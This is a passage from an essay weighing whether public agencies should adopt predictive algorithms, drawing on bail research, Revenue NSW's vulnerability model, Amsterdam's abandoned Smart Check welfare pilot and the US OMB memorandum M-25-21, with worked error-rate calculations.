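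Two of their objections would still apply if predictions became much more accurate. One is that an accurate prediction doesn't establish what an agency should do. A model might correctly identify claimants who will miss their next appointment, but it can't show whether sending a reminder or cutting their payments would help. The other is that predictions are hard to contest. People can't produce evidence that they won't commit a crime next year in the way that they could produce a payslip if accused of hiding wages.

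In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose that before an agency builds a tool, it discuss questions about whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. Some tools would fail this review and others could pass.

An agency that refuses the software may still have to make the prediction. A judge who sets bail has to guess whether the defendant will return to court, even without software. A benefits office has more alternatives, since it can apply one rule to everybody, check claims at random or offer help to anyone who asks. The case for refusal is strongest where the agency doesn't need to predict anything. The case applies less directly to fraud models, which don't predict the future.

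### The case for comparing systems with officials

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail in New York City for *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). To get around the selective labels problem, they used differences in leniency between judges who received similar cases. From the defendants whom lenient judges had released, an algorithm chose additional people to jail until the total share jailed matched that of a stricter judge. The researchers then compared the algorithm's choices with the stricter judge's.

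In their simulation, the algorithm could have cut failures to appear in court by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by about 42% without increasing those failures. Cass Sunstein argued in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019) that the judges' main mistake was to give too much weight to the current charge. They treated people with long records as low-risk if the latest charge was minor.

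Being wrongly jailed is no less harmful when a human judge made the mistake. If software would make fewer such mistakes, an official who rejects it because it is imperfect is choosing the option that harms more people. Older research also supports comparing software with human judgment. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 56 years of studies of mental health practitioners and found that, in the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were about 13% more accurate than the practitioners' judgment.

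The bail result comes from a simulation, however, and real judges can ignore an algorithm's advice. An average can also hide how errors are distributed. An official who misreads a form harms people in one caseload, while the same error in a program harms people in every office at once. Sunstein counts consistency among the advantages of algorithms, and it does make a fault easier to correct once somebody finds it, but more people are harmed until then.

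A fair comparison also requires the officials' error rate, which many agencies have never measured.

### The case for starting within limits

Some facts about a system emerge only when it handles real cases, so an agency that refuses every trial will never learn them. It could instead start with a small number of people, provided that it can detect errors quickly and undo them, and that a named official can stop the trial. People whom officials treat wrongly without the system also have an interest in the agency learning whether the system would do better.

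This argument is weak because it assumes that an agency can undo the harm. HMRC backdated the child benefit that it had wrongly suspended, but a payment in December doesn't cancel the interest on a loan that a parent took out in October. An agency that wants to call a wrongful stop reversible should keep paying until the claimant has replied, because backdating corrects the agency's accounts without reversing all of the claimant's losses.

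### A pilot with eight errors

Suppose officials wrongly stop 3% of the payments they review. An agency tests a program on 400 randomly chosen cases, has experienced staff recheck them all, and finds that the program would have wrongly stopped 8. That is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 3.9%.

The pilot hasn't shown whether the program makes fewer wrongful stops than the officials, so the agency can't yet justify announcing that it cuts them by a third. The interval for the program's error rate includes 3%, the officials' rate. If the program were exactly as bad as the officials, a test of 400 cases would still show eight errors or fewer about 15% of the time.

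Out of 100,000 payments a year, officials would wrongly stop 3,000. The program might wrongly stop from about 1,000 to 3,900, so switching to it could spare up to about 2,000 people or harm up to about 900 more.

The agency can check more cases before it makes a permanent choice. If the program's true error rate is 2%, a test of about 2,000 cases would have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 3%, and this agency handles that many in about a week. If it also had to measure the officials' error rate, it would need roughly 3,800 cases for the program and the same number for the officials. If the agency had to make a permanent choice today, people who want to compare systems with officials would have a good argument for the program, because 2% is still the best estimate of its error rate and the officials' 3,000 mistakes still matter even though they are familiar.

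A comparison between officials and a program should also count how many mistakes are corrected in time. Suppose officials wrongly stop 3% of payments and the program wrongly stops 2%. Officials reverse two-thirds of their mistakes before payday because claimants can phone the person who made the decision, while the agency reverses only a quarter of the program's. Then 1% of payments stay wrongly stopped under the officials and 1.5% under the program, even though the program makes fewer mistakes.

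No amount of testing would satisfy someone who objects to the prediction itself. If the program stopped payments because it predicted that claimants would break the rules next month, they would have no alleged act to disprove, even if the program were wrong only 1% of the time.

Now suppose the program has the same test results but instead picks out overdue fines to put on hold for a month while an official checks whether the debtor is in hardship. If it wrongly holds 3.9% of 100,000 fines, the state receives 3,900 payments a month late. At $200 a fine and 5% annual interest, the delays cost the state about $3,250 in total, plus any fines it then fails to collect.

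The agency can reasonably start using this program at once and measure its errors along the way. The agency is as uncertain about the error rate as before, but mistakes would now mostly harm the state. If the program misses a debtor in hardship, that person is no worse off than without it, as long as officials keep looking for hardship themselves.

### Revenue NSW and the emptied accounts

Revenue NSW uses its model for spotting vulnerable debtors in much the same way. It introduced the model to limit the damage from its earlier automation of garnishee orders, which require banks to hand over debtors' money. The agency issued 6,905 of these orders in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18, after automating the process, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024). It issued more than 1.6 million the following year, according to the Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021).

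Far fewer people lost money than those totals suggest, because the agency could send repeated orders for the same debtor and for most orders there was no money to take. Smith and colleagues report that only 2% of the 1.6 million orders succeeded, which is still 32,000.

Some people found out at a supermarket till that their account was empty. The agency's chief executive later responded to criticism in *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston*, pointing out that debtors receive at least three notices over 90 days before the agency considers an order. Those notices warn that the agency might take money from an account, but don't give a date.

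The Ombudsman had suggested by mid-2014 that the agency leave debtors a minimum balance, and opened an investigation in March 2016. That August the agency began telling banks to leave at least $447.70 in each account. In September 2018 it added the model to take vulnerable people off the list for automatic seizure.

The agency trained the model on about 60,000 people whom staff had already judged eligible for a refund, out of more than four million in its records. The model bases each debtor's score on age, address, fines and other details. Anyone who scores above 35% comes off the list, so the model can prevent a seizure but can't trigger one. A caseworker can then contact the person and offer an alternative to payment, such as drug rehabilitation or a training course.

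This arrangement also suited the agency, because vulnerable people were less likely to have money it could collect and more likely to ask for refunds that took staff time to process. An agency whose savings depend on refusing people would find it harder to be as generous. One Revenue NSW employee told Smith and colleagues that gaining trust would have been "a completely different story" if the model had chosen whose money to take.

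### Radical honesty and a fixed model

Managers at Revenue NSW called their way of dealing with critics "radical honesty". They met regularly with the Ombudsman, a legal aid service and trade unions, described what had gone wrong, and asked what they had overlooked. Staff who feared for their jobs could question managers at fortnightly meetings, and the managers sometimes replied that nobody knew the answer yet.

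One senior manager said this candour at first "took the levels of trust back a little bit", but that people later trusted the process because they had seen its problems. This fits the experiments in which admitting uncertainty reduced later disappointment, but it is one person's recollection, and nobody measured trust at either point. Most of the people who heard these admissions were officials and professional advocates, not debtors.

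The agency's method of updating the model is easier to copy. It used a fixed, tested version for daily work while a second version kept learning from new data. Analysts compared the two every few weeks at first, and later at least every three months. They replaced the fixed version only if the newer one was more accurate and they could still explain it. They also inspected sample cases where the results had changed. The agency chose decision trees over neural networks, which might have been more accurate but would have been harder to explain.

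### What the fall in complaints can show

Smith and colleagues cite an 87% fall in complaints as evidence that people accepted the model. The yearly figures make the model's share of the credit look smaller:

| Year to June | Complaints to the Ombudsman that needed action | Changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 214 | Investigation opened |
| 2017 | 118 | Minimum balance introduced |
| 2018 | 96 | – |
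| 2019 | 40 | Model introduced; official approval added |
| 2020 | 28 | Seizures suspended from 24 March |

Complaints had fallen by 118 before the model existed, nearly two-thirds of the total decline. The last year also included only about nine months of seizures. At the same rate, a full year would have produced about 38 complaints, almost as many as the year before.

The best evidence for the model is the fall from 96 to 40 in the year it began, when the number of orders was still rising. The model probably helped, but the agency also changed how it handled refunds during these years, and from March 2019 an official had to approve each day's orders. The NSW Ombudsman credited the agency's changes in general, naming the minimum balance as well as the model, but Smith and colleagues quote only the words about the model.

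The minimum balance also shows that an agency may not need a prediction, because it protects everyone with little money in their account, including people whom no model would classify as vulnerable.

Revenue NSW may be able to use its own records to separate the model's effect from the others. People who score 34% and 36% are almost alike, but only those above 35% come off the list. If the people just above the line later ask for fewer refunds and have fewer unpaid debts than those just below it, the model is probably the reason.

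### Insiders, accuracy and the law

Smith and colleagues interviewed 14 people about Revenue NSW, all from government or its regulators. The agency arranged access to many of the interviewees, checked the paper for accuracy and approved its publication. The researchers chose the case because it had gone well. They acknowledge that privacy reasons prevented them from interviewing debtors and that they didn't measure public trust directly. The study is therefore useful for learning what the agency did, but it is weak evidence that doing the same would work elsewhere.

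Its account of errors can also mislead. Smith and colleagues report a high rate of "false negatives", by which they mean people the model wrongly marked as vulnerable. These are usually called false positives. A reader who assumed the usual meaning would conclude that the model often missed vulnerable people, when in fact the agency found that the model often spared people who could have paid.

The agency also reported in 2018 that the model was 96% accurate at identifying people whom staff would have assessed as vulnerable. That result is excellent if it means the model found 96% of vulnerable people, but poor if it means the model classified 96% of all debtors correctly. Only about 1.5% of the agency's customers were known to be vulnerable, so a model that marked nobody as vulnerable would be right about 98.5% of the time.

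A vulnerable person whom the model misses can still lose money. Smith and colleagues say that neither kind of error could disadvantage anyone, but that is true only of people whom the model wrongly spares. The design also gave officials a reason to feel reassured about the vulnerable people it missed. From March 2019, an official approved each day's list, typically thousands of names, using a report that showed a green light for every rule the list satisfied, including the rule that nobody on it had a high vulnerability score. The lights were almost always green because the software had already applied the same rules to make the list.

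In 2024 the Ombudsman found that the seizure system was contrary to law from January 2016 to March 2019, because no official had made the decisions the law required. The Ombudsman also found that the system was "wrong" from then until March 2022, because it gave officials too little basis for their decisions and kept poor records of them. Relying on advice from the state's Solicitor General, the Ombudsman made no adverse finding about the version in use since March 2022. The NSW Government accepted all the recommendations.

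These findings concern the seizures. The investigation didn't examine the model, so the findings aren't evidence for or against it. But they do cast some doubt on the claim of radical honesty. In December 2018 the Ombudsman suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice on its automation. Nearly a year later Revenue NSW still hadn't done so and said it didn't need to. It asked the Crown Solicitor for advice only in 2022, after the Ombudsman had published a barrister's opinion that the system was unlawful.

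### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its system much more openly and then abandoned it. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted outside experts, chose a type of model that people could inspect, and left out gender, nationality and age. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and learned from 3,400 earlier investigations.

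In March 2022, a council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates told the city to stop, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had already removed some variables in response to the council's criticism, but it went ahead.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and persuaded the city to run tests on its confidential data. The results for the first version show how much depends on the choice of measure:

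| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. That share was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants. Among only those applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, non-Dutch applicants were about 70% more likely to be flagged. Dutch applicants fared worse on the last measure in the table.

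The developers then gave different weights to Western and non-Western applicants in the training data, which largely removed the gap the city had chosen to measure. The reweighting also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and left full-time parents at a greater disadvantage. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Smart Check did worse in a 2023 pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications. It sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers' process had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

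The training data probably contributed to the extra investigations, because more than half of the cases in it had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the score at which the model flagged someone might have fixed that. The new bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for some of it. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

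The published accounts also disagree about how the pilot worked. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center's version describes a human reviewing the same application alongside the model. If Lighthouse is right, the city gave up the comparison it most needed just as the model began screening real applicants.

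### Was Amsterdam right to stop?

The city official in charge of social affairs ended the Smart Check pilot in November 2023. The project manager had wanted to test for about another year, but conceded that the city couldn't definitely say the model wasn't discriminating. By the city's estimate, Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. The city had once projected savings of €2.4 million a year, but after the pilot it had no reason to expect them.

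When Amsterdam stopped using the software, it went back to relying on caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. More than half of investigations into applications had found no wrongdoing. The city promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Someone who thinks systems should be compared with officials could fairly complain that Amsterdam held only the software to account.

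Still, the city was right to stop. In Smart Check's entry on Overheid.nl, it had promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for the people of Amsterdam, and the results did not show that it was. An error also sent an honest applicant to investigators who could demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. The city's mistake was to treat the caseworkers' process as settled once the software was gone, even though the tests had given it a good reason to fix that process.

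Revenue NSW published far less about its model's errors than Amsterdam did about Smart Check's, but it had a better case for using its model because the most common error was to leave someone's money alone. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, suggested that the city build something closer to the Australian model, such as a system to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. If that system made an error, the usual result would be an unnecessary letter.

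### Rules that force a decision

Amsterdam had a politician willing to end a project that staff wanted to continue. Other agencies may let a trial become permanent without anyone deciding that it has succeeded. A rule can prevent this by requiring agencies to stop by a set date unless they have met certain conditions.

The American government adopted such a rule in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train staff and provide human oversight. They must also offer people a way to appeal and consider feedback from users and the public. They had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any high-impact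 system that doesn't meet the requirements.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after stating in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must review each waiver every year and report it to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots can also proceed without meeting all the requirements.

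The memorandum rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which must stop using a system if it lacks evidence. But it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require a system to outperform officials. An agency whose program made eight errors in 400 cases could truthfully report that it had tested the program and keep using it. A pass mark set in advance would close that gap. For example, the agency might continue only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the program's error rate is below the officials' rate of 3%.

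Counting completed assessments would therefore be a poor way to judge how well agencies complied in 2026. Suppose they listed 300 high-impact systems and reported that 280 met the requirements, 20 had waivers and none had been discontinued. Every system might have been good enough, or the tests might have been too easy. An outside auditor could find out by choosing 20 of the 280 at random and asking for the test results, the pass mark and the date the agency set it.

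A worse problem is that the waiver for critical operations becomes easier to justify as the officials who used to do the work leave. An agency that wants to keep the option of refusing the software has to keep enough trained staff to handle the cases without it.
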